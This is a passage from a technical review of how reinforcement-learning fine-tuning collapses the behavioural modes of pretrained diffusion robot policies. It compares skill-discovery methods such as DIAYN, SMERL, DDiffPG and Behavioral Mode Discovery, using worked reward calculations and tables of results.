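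The plane task also shows that fine-tuning can remove modes even when the reward doesn't favour one. All four peaks were equally high, yet steering and DPPO dropped goals even after the smaller rotation. Differences in how easily the pretrained policy could reach each new goal may have been enough to start the collapse, since a policy gradient strengthens the successes that occur most often.

In Avoid, by contrast, the demonstrations and fine-tuning used the same task, so a mismatch between them is an unlikely cause. Longhini and colleagues suggest that the routes' different lengths explain the loss, because discounting makes shorter routes worth more. Checking whether the surviving routes were the shortest would test this, but they don't report the length or return of each route.

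Neither half of the explanation clearly fits Lift. The two ends of the peg look interchangeable, and nothing in the task description suggests that one grasp earns more reward. The policy initially failed in 86% of episodes, and in the three-outcome example frequent failure let the more common success pull ahead. But Reach started with a 68% failure rate and kept both modes, so a high failure rate doesn't always lead to collapse.

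If the same mode remained after every run, that would suggest an advantage in the reward or the pretrained policy, whereas variation between runs would suggest chance. Kitchen is the only task with this information, and all the methods there converged on the same sequence. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't show whether the reward or the pretrained policy made that sequence more likely.

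The reward also can't explain why methods trained on the same task differed so much. In ANYmal, the residual policy kept nearly all the goals and steering kept one, while in Lift, the residual policy kept one grasp and steering used both. Part of the reason may be what each method can change. In ANYmal, the choice of goal depends largely on the latent noise, which steering controls directly and a residual policy leaves random. A small correction can improve the robot's gait without sending it to a different goal. In Avoid, however, the hand passes several junctions in a row, and a small correction at each may be enough to redirect it.

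According to *CFG-Policy*, corrections to actions may not be expressive enough to explore several modes. These results suggest that this limitation can be useful when the modes already exist and need only small improvements. However, each method had three runs and the correction size was tuned to each task, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that all of them can collapse.

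### Adding general exploration bonuses

A natural remedy is to reward the policy for exploring. Longhini and colleagues tried this in ANYmal by adding one of two standard bonuses to steering, either an entropy bonus or random network distillation (RND), which rewards reaching unfamiliar states. RND trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the prediction error as the bonus. The error is large for states the robot has rarely visited.

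With either bonus, steering succeeded in 100% of episodes but still covered only one of the four goals, with an entropy of 0.00. Longhini and colleagues tested the bonuses with only one method on one task, and don't state how large the bonuses were. Stronger bonuses might have preserved more goals, perhaps with a lower success rate.

However, both bonuses are likely to fall short. The steering policy picks new noise for every chunk, so it can earn an entropy bonus by varying the noise in ways that hardly affect where the robot walks. RND's bonus for a goal fades as the robot visits it more often, and after that only the task reward influences which goal it chooses. Neither bonus compares one episode with another, so neither penalises a robot for walking to the same goal every time.

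## Learning distinct skills without a task reward: DIAYN and its successors

Unlike entropy and novelty bonuses, skill discovery compares a policy's behaviours with one another. The policy receives a mode code z, a label that means nothing at first, and is rewarded when the code can be inferred from the states it visits. If the policy takes the same path to the same goal under two codes, it gets little reward, so training pushes it to behave differently under each. The reward doesn't depend on any task, so this training can come before training on a task reward.

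### Guessing the code from the states

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), aimed to find as many behaviours as possible that an agent can reliably carry out. They count two behaviours as different only if they end in different states. If code 1 always ends in one place and codes 2 and 3 both end in another, the agent has two behaviours, even if its movements under codes 2 and 3 look different. In a test with 30 codes, the agent learned to reach different small areas of a grid under different codes, despite random pushes.

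*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a method for simulated robots.

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a code z, with every code equally likely, and keeps it until the end.
2. The policy π(a | s, z) chooses actions based on the state and the code.
3. After each step, an inference model looks at the state and estimates the probability q(z | s) of each code.
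4. The policy earns log q(z | s) − log p(z) for the true code, where p(z) is the probability of drawing it.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, and the inference model trains on the true codes.

The inference model takes states as input, not actions, because some actions have no visible effect. For example, if a robot grips a cup harder without moving it, an observer sees no difference. Longhini and colleagues give much the same reason for their seven-jointed arm.

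### Where the reward comes from

The reward in step 4 comes from the mutual information between codes and states. This is the uncertainty about the code before seeing a state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)].

The average E runs over the codes and the states that the policy visits with them. Computing the true probability p(z | s) would require knowing how often every code leads to every state, so the method uses the inference model's estimate q(z | s). Adding and subtracting log q(z | s) gives

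I(S; Z) = E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)] + E[KL(p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s))].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right, which is the average reward, is a lower bound on the mutual information. Both networks are trained to raise this bound. The inference model does so by bringing q closer to p, and the policy does so by changing which states each code leads to. Longhini and colleagues later applied this bound to pretrained generative policies.

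With four equally likely codes, −log p(z) is log 4, or 1.39.

| Probability given to the true code | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 |
| 10% | −0.92 |

The term log p(z) is constant, but it matters if the robot can end an episode early. Without it, even a 90% confident guess would give a reward of −0.11 per step, so the best policy would end the episode as soon as possible.

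DIAYN also adds an entropy bonus, so its full objective is I(S; Z) + αH(A | S, Z), with α set to 0.1. The bonus rewards random actions within each skill (the behaviour under one code). Skills that act randomly near each other stray into each other's states, so they must move apart to stay distinguishable. In a test with a moving point, a small α left large areas unexplored, while a very large α made the skills hard to tell apart.

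VIC can also learn the probabilities p(z), so that it chooses codes with higher reward more often. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by adding it to their own method, DIAYN, with 50 codes, and the effective number of codes fell by a factor of about ten. Codes that were already distinct were chosen more often and so received more training, much as the more common success gained probability in the three-outcome example. Keeping p(z) uniform prevents this imbalance in training.

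### What the skills were worth on a task

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, the skills included running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flipping and falling over. On Hopper, a one-legged body, they included hopping forwards, balancing and diving. Several skills earned a high task reward without being trained on it.

The four-legged Ant did worse. Its skills made it walk in curves, and none earned a reward above 1,000 on the standard task of running forwards. An ant that does nothing earns nearly that much, because the task includes a bonus for staying upright.

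Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill with the highest task reward on each body and trained it further on that reward. On average over five seeds, it learned faster than a randomly initialised policy on all three bodies. However, they did not count the steps spent learning the skills, because they assumed that only the task reward is hard to obtain.

This kind of fine-tuning discards all but one skill at the start, so it doesn't show whether several skills survive a task reward. The same is true of the usual benchmark procedure today. In *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) trained each method for 2 million steps without a task reward, then spent 4,000 steps trying out random skills and 96,000 fine-tuning the best one. DIAYN scored noticeably higher than in the benchmark's original results. They attribute this to testing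 every skill from the starting state, so choosing the right skill visibly affected the final score.

In another experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues kept all the skills and trained a second policy to switch between them. The ant had to visit five points in order, and it received a task reward only when it reached each one. This method did better than three standard methods without skills, and better still when the inference model saw only the position of the ant's centre of mass. With that restriction, the ant could no longer earn the reward for distinct skills by holding its legs differently.

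### Small differences and useless skills

The inference model can tell codes apart from small differences in behaviour. Suppose an arm passes a bar on the left under all four codes but holds its elbow at a slightly different angle for each. If the model identifies the code from the angle with 99% confidence, the policy earns a reward of 1.38 per step. Passing the bar on the right under two of the codes could add at most 0.01. Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the entropy bonus partly to counter this problem.

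Later methods also reward distance. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), each code stands for a direction in a learned map of the states, and the policy gets more reward the further it travels in that direction. A limit on the map's slope prevents the network from inflating a tiny movement into a large one. But under ordinary distance, swinging an arm can be rewarded as much as moving an object. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) therefore learns a distance that gives more weight to things that are hard to control, such as objects, than to joint angles.

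*COLLIE* (2026) still describes rewards based on mutual information alone as prone to static behaviours. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the DIAYN bound but splits the observation among several inference models, each with its own reward. *UpSkill* (2026) adapts the bound to language models to make their responses more varied.

The reward can also discourage exploration. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that the inference model has not yet learned which code leads to an unfamiliar state, so the policy gets less reward for going there. In the example with four codes, moving from a state where the model gives the correct code a 90% probability to one where it gives it 10% lowers the reward by 2.2 per step.

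Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* that this makes it risky to simply add the diversity reward to a task reward. If the robot gets a task reward only when it succeeds, it loses diversity reward on every unfamiliar step towards a solution it has not yet found. It could get more reward by reaching for four different wrong objects, one per code.

### SMERL: paying for diversity only near the best return

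The five varied policies in the disturbance tests of Kumar and colleagues came from a method called structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning (SMERL). It pays the DIAYN reward only in episodes that go nearly as well as possible:

reward = task reward + α(log q(z | s) − log p(z)) if R ≥ R* − ε,

and the task reward alone otherwise. R is the episode's return, R* is the best achievable return and ε is the tolerance. To estimate R*, Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and take its highest return.

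Reaching for a wrong object now earns nothing, but which solutions qualify for the bonus depends on the tolerance ε. In the earlier example with discounting, the short route has a return of 0.366 and the long one 0.271. A tolerance of 0.05 would exclude the long route from the bonus, and 0.1 would include it.

In a navigation test with six codes, SMERL found distinct paths to the goal, while nearly all the ordinary agent's paths were straight lines. Adding the two rewards without a threshold gave results worse than or similar to SMERL's in most of the disturbance tests. It did better only on the two-legged Walker, mainly when its motors failed.

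Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised version with enough codes, the resulting set of policies is the best preparation for a certain class of changes. A change belongs to this class if the behaviour that is best afterwards was already within ε of the best before, and if the change does not alter that behaviour's trajectory. For example, the class includes placing a box on the left-hand route if the right-hand route was nearly as good. The theorem does not cover the benefits in the motor tests, because a weaker motor changes every movement.

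SMERL still has the problem of small differences. If a task has two routes and the policy has five codes, some codes must share a route, and the policy can still get the bonus by moving the joints differently under each code. Kumar and colleagues also leave open how many codes to use.

### DDiffPG: separate critics for separate modes

In *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient*, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion policy without demonstrations, using *Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient* (DDiffPG). DDiffPG looks for modes among the successful trajectories instead of using a fixed number of codes.

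1. The robot explores with a novelty bonus, max(n(s′) − αn(s), 0), where n is the random network distillation error described earlier. It earns the bonus when a step leads from a familiar state s to a less familiar state s′.
2. The program groups successful trajectories by shape. It measures their distance with dynamic time warping, which matches up similar paths even if the robot followed them at different speeds. It then merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a set threshold. Each group counts as a mode, and failed trajectories join the nearest group.
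3. Each mode trains its own critic Q. A further critic learns only from the novelty bonus, so exploration continues after the robot has found a solution.
4. The program draws a batch of stored actions from every mode and shifts each action slightly in the direction that the mode's critic rates higher: a + η∇Q(s, a).
5. It joins the batches and trains the diffusion policy to imitate the shifted actions.

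The program repeats the grouping every 100 iterations. Each new group inherits the critic of the old group with which it overlaps most.

Giving each mode its own critic and batches removes two causes of collapse. With a single critic, training favours a short route over a long one at the junction because the long route has a lower return. A separate critic for the long route compares it only with earlier attempts at that route. Each mode also contributes a batch of stored data, so modes that the current policy rarely uses still receive training.

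Li and colleagues ran tests in four mazes with a four-legged robot and on four tasks with a robot arm, all with a reward only for success. They counted the modes that appeared in 20 episodes. The table compares DDiffPG with TD3, an established method whose policy outputs one action per state. TD3 found one mode in every task.

| Task | Possible modes | Modes, DDiffPG | Steps per episode, DDiffPG | Steps per episode, TD3 |
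|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 (one goal) | 2 | 2 | 76 | 59 |
| Maze 2 (two goals) | 2 | 2 | 67 | 36 |
| Maze 3 (two goals) | 5 | 4.3 | 143 | 83 |
| Maze 4 (two goals) | 4 | 3.8 | 151 | 88 |
| Reach past an obstacle | 4 | 2.8 | 24 | 18 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 2 | 2 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Close a drawer | 4 | 3.5 | 24 | 22 |
| Open a cabinet | 2 | 2 | 21 | 14 |

DDiffPG succeeded in at least 98% of episodes in every task. Its episodes were longer, partly because it kept using the longer routes. A user can avoid those routes by selecting a mode, because the policy trains with a label for each mode. The label is sometimes hidden during training, so the policy can also run without it and choose a mode at random.

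Three other methods in the comparison also used generative policies with the same novelty bonus, but none found more than one mode in any task. This fits the result on ANYmal, where a novelty bonus failed to preserve the other goals. But Li and colleagues did not test the separate critics and the balanced batches one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Counting modes over 20 episodes is also a poor measure of how evenly the policy uses them, since a mode that appears once counts in full. In Maze 1, the starting position varies and the policy learned to take the shorter route from each start, so its two modes could reflect two kinds of starting position. Jia and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring entropy separately for each start.

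To test replanning, Li and colleagues placed random obstacles in a maze. If the robot stayed in one place for ten steps, a simple planner switched it to another mode. The robot reached a goal in every run, in 162 steps on average. TD3 succeeded in half of its runs and took 310 steps on average, often staying in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The planner could make several attempts within one episode, which helps only if the policy has other modes to try.

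DDiffPG takes about five times as long to train as TD3. It also compares trajectories only by the positions of the robot's body or hand, so it would treat two gaits along the same path as one mode. Li and colleagues suggest using a learned description of each trajectory instead. They also consider DDiffPG suitable for fine-tuning policies that start from existing data, but all their experiments train policies from scratch.

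### Rewarding distance between actions

Two papers from November 2025 take the idea in different directions. The maze policies of Wang and colleagues, which recovered well from blocked paths, came from a method called diversity-regularised actor-critic (DrAC). It has no codes or inference model. In each state, the program samples pairs of actions x and y from the policy and adds a bonus in proportion to

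D(s) = E[log ‖x − y‖].

This needs only samples, so it works for policies whose action probabilities have no simple formula. The program raises the weight of the bonus when D is below a chosen target and lowers it when D is above the target.

The logarithm prevents the policy from scoring well with a few tight clusters. Suppose half the actions lie near −1 and half near +1, and actions in the same cluster are 0.01 apart. The average distance between two actions is then about 1.0, but only 0.67 if the actions are spread evenly from −1 to +1. The average logarithm of the distance is −1.96 for the clusters and −0.81 for the even spread, so the even spread scores higher. The bonus therefore also rewards variation within a mode, and the task reward has to rule out the actions between the modes that hit the bar.

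Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of policy in mazes with several goals. A network that turns noise into an action in a single pass reached the most goals, as did an older method with the same kind of network. A diffusion policy with 20 denoising steps reached fewer goals and took four times as long to train, but it still did better than an earlier method with the same diffusion design, which controls variety only by scaling extra noise. However, the bonus compares actions in one state, so it would also reward different elbow movements along a single route.

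### Varied training data for robot models

Yang and colleagues use skill discovery to produce training data for vision-language-action robot models such as π₀. Their method, Discover, Learn and Reinforce (DLR), seeks diversity only among successful behaviours and uses human demonstrations as examples of success.

1. **Discover.** An encoder network sorts the states in the demonstrations into three patterns, each with its own code.
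2. **Learn.** A small policy imitates the demonstrations, with the code as an extra input.
3. **Reinforce.** PPO fine-tunes the policy on success alone, drawing the three codes equally often.

The last stage has no diversity reward. Equal sampling guarantees that every code continues to receive training, but it doesn't prevent two codes from converging on the same route. Yang and colleagues give a theorem on why they should stay apart. It assumes that failures separate the patterns, that at most a share δ of a code's trajectories initially belong to other patterns, and that the KL divergence from the code's starting behaviour never exceeds E. The pull of the other patterns on the update is then at most

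√B × √(δ + √(E/2)),

where B limits the average squared size of the gradients.

This guarantee is weak if fine-tuning changes the policy much. Raising a code's success rate from 50% to 90% requires an E of at least 0.37, so even with δ = 0 the limit is 0.65√B. PPO's clip doesn't keep E small, because it restricts only single updates.

In the experiments, DLR found different solutions from the same starting state. To put a book into an upright holder, the arm turned it clockwise under one code and anticlockwise under another. When a cup blocked a stove door, the arm either lifted the cup away or pushed it aside. The average distance between trajectories was 26.4, compared with 10.5 for a policy trained by ordinary imitation followed by PPO. The variation in trajectory direction hardly changed, from 0.083 to 0.085.

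Yang and colleagues then generated equal amounts of data with both methods on 90 tasks and used it to pretrain two models, π₀ and OpenVLA. After brief fine-tuning on human demonstrations of new tasks, the models had these average success rates.

| Model | No robot pretraining on the 90 tasks | Data from ordinary training | Data from DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.2% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| OpenVLA | 5.9% | 9.4% | 16.7% |

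The varied data helped in all four groups of new tasks, but by very different amounts. For OpenVLA, success rose from 19% to 34% on tasks with new goals and only from 3.0% to 3.7% on tasks with new objects.

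## Finding a policy's modes before adding the task reward: the BMD method

Longhini and colleagues propose Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD), which applies the DIAYN reward to a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. BMD first trains a small network to make the policy produce its different behaviours on demand, and only then adds the task reward. DIAYN builds its skills from random movements, so many of the skills are useless for any task. A pretrained policy mostly produces movements like those in its demonstrations, so the distinct behaviours BMD finds are more likely to be useful.

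### How a mode code selects the noise

BMD adds a mode code to DSRL's steering policy. The pretrained policy stays frozen, and an episode runs as follows.

1. The program draws one of K codes, all equally likely, and keeps it until the end of the episode.
2. The steering policy takes the state s and the code z and outputs a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws the noise w.
3. The frozen policy turns w into a chunk of four actions, and the robot carries them out.
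4. The inference model looks at the resulting state and estimates the probability q(z | s) of each code.
5. The steering policy earns λ(log q(z | s) − log p(z)), where p(z) is 1/K and λ is a weight.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat with new noise but the same code.

After a batch of episodes, PPO updates the steering policy and its critic, and the inference model trains on the true codes.

The code, like a route, lasts for the whole episode, and the steering policy learns which noise to choose in each state to keep the robot on that route.

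In the earlier DSRL example, a steering policy with one Gaussian could avoid the bar only by choosing a side. With two codes, it can centre the noise on −1 (left) under one code and on +1 (right) under the other. If both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 0.5, each code produces its intended route 97.7% of the time, and drawing the codes equally often keeps both routes in use.

This can also change how often the policy uses each route. If the pretrained policy splits 9 to 1 between two equally rewarded routes, a KL penalty keeps that split, whereas giving each route its own code makes it even.

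The user has to choose K, the number of codes, in advance. Longhini and colleagues mostly tried 4, 8 or 16, and used 64 in Kitchen. They prefer slightly more codes than modes. Some codes may then share a mode, but having too few codes is riskier. Avoid has 24 routes, so with 16 codes the intrinsic reward could reach its maximum when the policy uses only 16 of them. A code that produces two routes adds no more intrinsic reward than a code that always produces the same one, so the task reward could remove the other eight routes without lowering the intrinsic reward.

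### Stage one: separating the codes

For the first 200 epochs, the steering policy earns only the intrinsic reward. An epoch here is a round of episodes followed by updates.

At the start, the robot behaves much the same under every code. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. The robot needs the inference model's output to make its behaviours distinct, but the inference model can't learn to tell the behaviours apart until they are distinct.

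Chance differences between codes can start the process. Suppose there are two codes, and the robot happens to go left in 55% of episodes under code 1 and in 45% under code 2. Once the inference model has learned this, going left under code 1 earns log(0.55/0.5) = 0.10 per step and going right earns −0.11. PPO therefore makes left more likely under code 1 and right more likely under code 2. When the split reaches 90 to 10, the rewards are 0.59 and −1.61, so the incentive to behave differently under each code is stronger.

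Long episodes make this harder because the steering policy has to keep to one behaviour for many steps while the inference model is still learning what that behaviour is. Longhini and colleagues therefore start with short episodes. They keep the length constant for the first 100 epochs, then increase it by a fixed amount every 20 epochs, allowing about five increases before the task reward is added. At first the codes only have to differ in their opening movements, and later they have to differ over a whole route.

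In Avoid, some choices between routes come late in the episode. Short episodes may end before the robot reaches those choices, so the codes can separate there only once the episodes are longer.

### Stage two: adding the task reward

After epoch 200, the reward for each step becomes

r = task reward + λ(log q(z | s) − log p(z)).

Longhini and colleagues add the task reward late because a strong task signal could select one mode before the others have been found. In the earlier example, the short route is worth 0.366 and the long one 0.271, so if the task reward is present from the start, the short route earns 0.095 more under both codes. The intrinsic reward is still close to zero at that point, because the inference model predicts the code no better than chance. Both codes may therefore move to the short route, leaving the inference model no difference in routes to learn from.

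If each code already has its own route, switching to a shared route loses intrinsic reward. Suppose the inference model assigns the correct code a probability of 1 whenever the routes differ and 1/2 when both codes use the short route. The intrinsic reward is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step on separate routes and zero on a shared one. With a discount of 0.99, an episode that ends on success and a limit of 300 steps, code 2 has these options.

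| λ | Join code 1 on the short route | Keep the long route | Wander recognisably until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.79 | 1.98 |

The policy earns the most reward by giving up the long route at λ = 0.001 and by keeping it at 0.01. At 0.03, the intrinsic reward is so large that the robot does better by never finishing the task. In this example, λ has to lie between about 0.002 and 0.017. Longhini and colleagues' tasks also give rewards before the end of an episode, so a suitable λ for them would depend on the size of those rewards.

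### Combining BMD with other fine-tuning methods

If the task requires movements that the frozen policy can't produce, an engineer can combine BMD with a method that changes the actions themselves.

With a residual policy, the steering policy chooses the noise, the frozen policy generates an action chunk from it, and the residual network corrects the chunk. With DPPO, the steering policy chooses the starting noise, and PPO also updates the denoising network. Both use the combined reward for training. The robot keeps taking different routes under different mode codes, so training data continues to come from each route.

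Longhini and colleagues found that the inference model should then learn very slowly. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to code 1 on the short route. If the task reward draws code 2 onto that route, code 2 receives a reward of log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9 per step, before multiplying by λ. A model that learned quickly would soon assign both codes a probability of 50% there, and this penalty would disappear. A slow model keeps the penalty longer, giving PPO time to move code 2 back. The model still has to learn a little, because the robot reaches states as it improves that never occurred during the first stage.

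After training, a user can keep the steering policy and select a behaviour by its code, or remove the steering policy and draw ordinary Gaussian noise again. Removing it makes sense only in the combined versions, because if BMD has trained only the steering policy, removing it restores the pretrained policy.

For the combined versions, the training noise should resemble the noise used afterwards. If the policy learned a route only for noise values above 3, that route would come up in about 0.1% of draws from a standard Gaussian. Longhini and colleagues mention a penalty on steering noise that departs from this distribution, but their formula for the combined reward doesn't include it.

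### The noise has to affect the action

The steering policy controls only the starting noise. If that noise has no effect on the action, the robot behaves the same way under every code and the intrinsic reward stays at zero.

For frozen policies, Longhini and colleagues use a sampler with two denoising steps and no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the action in a given state. But DPPO needs fresh noise to compute the probability of each denoising step, and this noise can outweigh the starting noise's effect on the action.

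*Adjoint Matching* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion and flow models, calls a sampler memoryless if the finished sample is independent of the starting noise. It shows that the standard diffusion sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, is memoryless when the steps are very small. It recommends a memoryless sampler for fine-tuning under a KL penalty, because the starting noise otherwise biases the result away from the penalty's target distribution. BMD, however, requires the finished sample to depend on the starting noise.

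Longhini and colleagues therefore combine BMD with the version of DPPO that has two denoising steps, and report no BMD results for the full-chain version. A shorter chain adds fresh noise fewer times, so it is less likely to erase the effect of the starting noise that the steering policy chose. If each step halved that effect, 25% would remain after two steps and about a millionth after twenty. But the condition in *Adjoint Matching* concerns how much noise the sampler adds, so using few steps doesn't guarantee that the starting noise matters. A direct test would be to change w while holding the fresh noise fixed, and measure how much the action changes.

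A policy can be hard to steer even without fresh noise. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them in the Right Direction* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a version of π₀.₅ trained on LIBERO, changing the noise by one unit moved each number in the action chunk by only about 0.001 on average. When the robot reached for the wrong object, nearly every noise sample produced the same mistake.

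The remedy from Gökmen and colleagues, Contrastive Direction Steering, adds learned offsets to the network's internal representation of the actions at every denoising step. Like BMD's first stage, the training needs no labels or task reward. Each offset must have a similar effect in different scenes and a different effect from the other offsets. A person or another model then specifies where the robot's hand should go, and the program chooses how strongly to apply each offset. On a set of 62 hard LIBERO tasks, the method raised the success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%. The researchers note that noise could in principle produce the same actions, but only at much larger and rarer values.

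Steering by noise works on some large models. Wagenmaker and colleagues used DSRL to raise π₀'s success at switching on a real toaster from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20. That result requires only one successful behaviour, but BMD needs noise that leads to several.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Control*, describe the opposite problem: diffusion policies in which a tiny change in noise can cause a large and unpredictable change in the trajectory. Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable in a policy with several well-separated modes. They instead learn a continuous behaviour code from the demonstrations, with similar codes for similar trajectories, and train the diffusion policy with this code as an extra input. A small change in the code should then cause only a small change in behaviour. However, the code has to be part of pretraining, whereas BMD can start from a policy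 that is already trained.

### What the measure of multimodality measures

Longhini and colleagues justify the intrinsic reward as an estimate of how multimodal a policy is. Their argument starts with the mutual information between noise and action in a given state:

I(W; A | S) = E[KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ p(· | s))].

Here π(· | s, w) is the distribution of actions for one noise value, and p(· | s) is the distribution of actions across all noise values. BMD assumes that a policy's modes come from its latent noise, so that different noise values lead to different actions in some states. Under this assumption, the mutual information is provably positive.

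The proof doesn't work in reverse. It uses only the fact that noise changes the action, which is also true of many single-mode policies. Suppose one policy's action is 0.3w plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its actions form a single peak at zero, but the mutual information is ½ log(1 + 0.09/0.01) = 1.15. A second policy, with the same random error, moves to −1 for negative noise and +1 for positive noise. It has two separate modes, but its mutual information is only log 2 = 0.69.

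Without the random error, the first policy's mutual information would be infinite. It is also infinite for any sampler that adds no fresh noise and whose action varies continuously with w, however many modes the sampler has. The proof avoids this case by assuming that noise and actions are discrete.

Datres and colleagues call this kind of measure meaningless for diffusion and flow policies, because nothing limits how much information passes from noise to action. They use mutual information for another family of policies, in which an encoder network compresses each demonstrated action into a code, but that code may also carry details unrelated to modes. They therefore calculate the minimum information the code must carry to recover the mode, which is 0.95 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) for four equally likely modes and a 10% error rate. A policy can exceed this minimum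 and still lack the modes, so using the formula requires a measured error rate, and measuring it requires the mode labels that BMD is meant to work without.

### From actions to visited states

Longhini and colleagues instead measure how much information the states the robot visits carry about the noise. Noise affects the next state only through the action, so the next state can't carry more information about the noise than the action does. Suppose four ranges of noise lead to four equally likely actions, but these actions form two pairs, and the actions within each pair differ only in grip force and lead to the same next state. The action then carries log 4 = 1.39 nats of information about the noise range, and the next state carries log 2 = 0.69.

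BMD also replaces the noise with the mode code, because the noise changes with every chunk. Its measure is therefore I(Z; S), the mutual information between the code and the visited states. BMD estimates this with the lower bound that Eysenbach and colleagues used.

Using states filters out less than this argument suggests. In Reach and Lift, the state includes the joint positions, so the inference model could still infer a code from the elbow's angle. In Avoid, this can't happen because the state contains only the hand's target and actual positions. Some of Longhini and colleagues' formulas also give the inference model the action as an input, which would let in the differences that using states is meant to exclude.

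Differences in position can be trivial too. If one route is wide enough for four lanes, each of four codes can correspond to a different lane, and the measure reaches its maximum of 1.39 even though there is only one route. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* explains that mutual information does not depend on distance. Shrinking every distance in the state space by a factor of 1,000 leaves the mutual information unchanged.

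Longhini and colleagues reduce the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the inference model's inputs during training. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and each of two codes leads to its own fixed position. If the positions are 0.001 apart, the best possible model gives the true code a probability of 50.1%, barely better than guessing. If they are 0.04 apart, it gives 99.97%. The noise sets a rough minimum size for differences that count. Its standard deviation was 1.0, 0.01 or 0.001 depending on the task, so although BMD needs no mode labels, someone still has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

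### The test with one, two and four modes

To check the measure, Longhini and colleagues trained three policies on the plane with four goals, using demonstrations that led to one, two or four of the goals. For each policy, they trained a steering policy and an inference model with four codes, and evaluated them on 1,024 trajectories with randomly drawn codes.

The results can be checked by hand. With four equally likely codes, −log p(z) is always log 4 = 1.386. The average of −log q(z | s) is the inference model's loss, so the mutual information estimate should equal log 4 minus that loss. The last column below gives what the mutual information would be if every visited state revealed the goal and the codes were divided equally among the goals.

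| Goals demonstrated | Reported estimate (nats) | Loss | log 4 − loss | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

The figures agree to within about 0.01, which rounding can explain. Since the loss determines the estimate, the fall in the loss is not independent evidence that the measure works.

The estimate rises with the number of goals but falls short of the ideal for two and four goals. Some shortfall is expected because every episode starts at the centre of the plane, where the position reveals nothing about the code. If the inference model's predictions were at chance in 24% of states and perfect in the rest, the estimate for four goals would be 1.05. The estimate is therefore not a direct count of modes, since a policy with fewer modes that separate sooner could score as high as one with more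 modes.

The result for one goal is encouraging because slightly different paths for the four codes would have earned a reward, but the codes evidently did not produce them. However, the goals in this test are far apart, and the state is just a position on the plane. A single wide route, or an arm whose elbow can move freely, would be a harder test.

The measure also depends on the number of codes. With 16 codes and four modes, assigning four codes to each mode gives log 4 = 1.39 nats, but the maximum is log 16 = 2.77 nats. The policy can exceed 1.39 nats only by making codes within the same mode distinguishable, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has more modes.

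The measure also doesn't show how often the pretrained policy uses each mode. The steering policy can find noise that leads to a rare behaviour, so a route that appears in 1% of ordinary runs can count as much as one that appears in half of them. This makes BMD useful for recovering rare modes, but a high value after the first stage doesn't show that the pretrained policy used its modes about equally often.

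## What staged training kept, lost and cost

Longhini and colleagues combined BMD with three fine-tuning methods: a residual policy, steering, and DPPO with two denoising steps. In most of the robot tasks, the policies kept more modes with BMD than without it, usually at about the same success rate. But they rarely kept every mode, and BMD helped some methods more than others.

### Results on the robot tasks

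Each entry below gives the result without BMD, then with it, averaged over three runs. On ANYmal and Kitchen, the experiments combined BMD only with steering.

| Task (modes) | Method | Success | Modes covered | Mode entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | Residual | 100% → 99% | 2 → 2 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| Reach | Steering | 98% → 100% | 2 → 2 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Reach | DPPO | 93% → 98% | 2 → 2 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
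| Lift (2) | Residual | 100% → 99% | 1 → 2 | 0.00 → 1.00 |
| Lift | Steering | 78% → 88% | 0.67 → 1.67 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Lift | DPPO | 99% → 99% | 1 → 1 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Avoid (24) | Residual | 98% → 99% | 1 → 7.33 | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| Avoid | Steering | 100% → 100% | 2 → 10 | 0.01 → 0.58 |
| Avoid | DPPO | 100% → 94% | 6.33 → 9.67 | 0.13 → 0.57 |
| ANYmal (4) | Steering | 100% → 97% | 1 → 3.67 | 0.00 → 0.91 |
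| Kitchen (24) | Steering | 99% → 82% | 1 → 2.33 | 0.01 → 0.30 |

On Reach, all three methods already kept both routes, so BMD could add little. It didn't make DPPO use the routes more evenly. DPPO's entropy was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.43, which is consistent with two balanced runs and one that nearly always took the same route.

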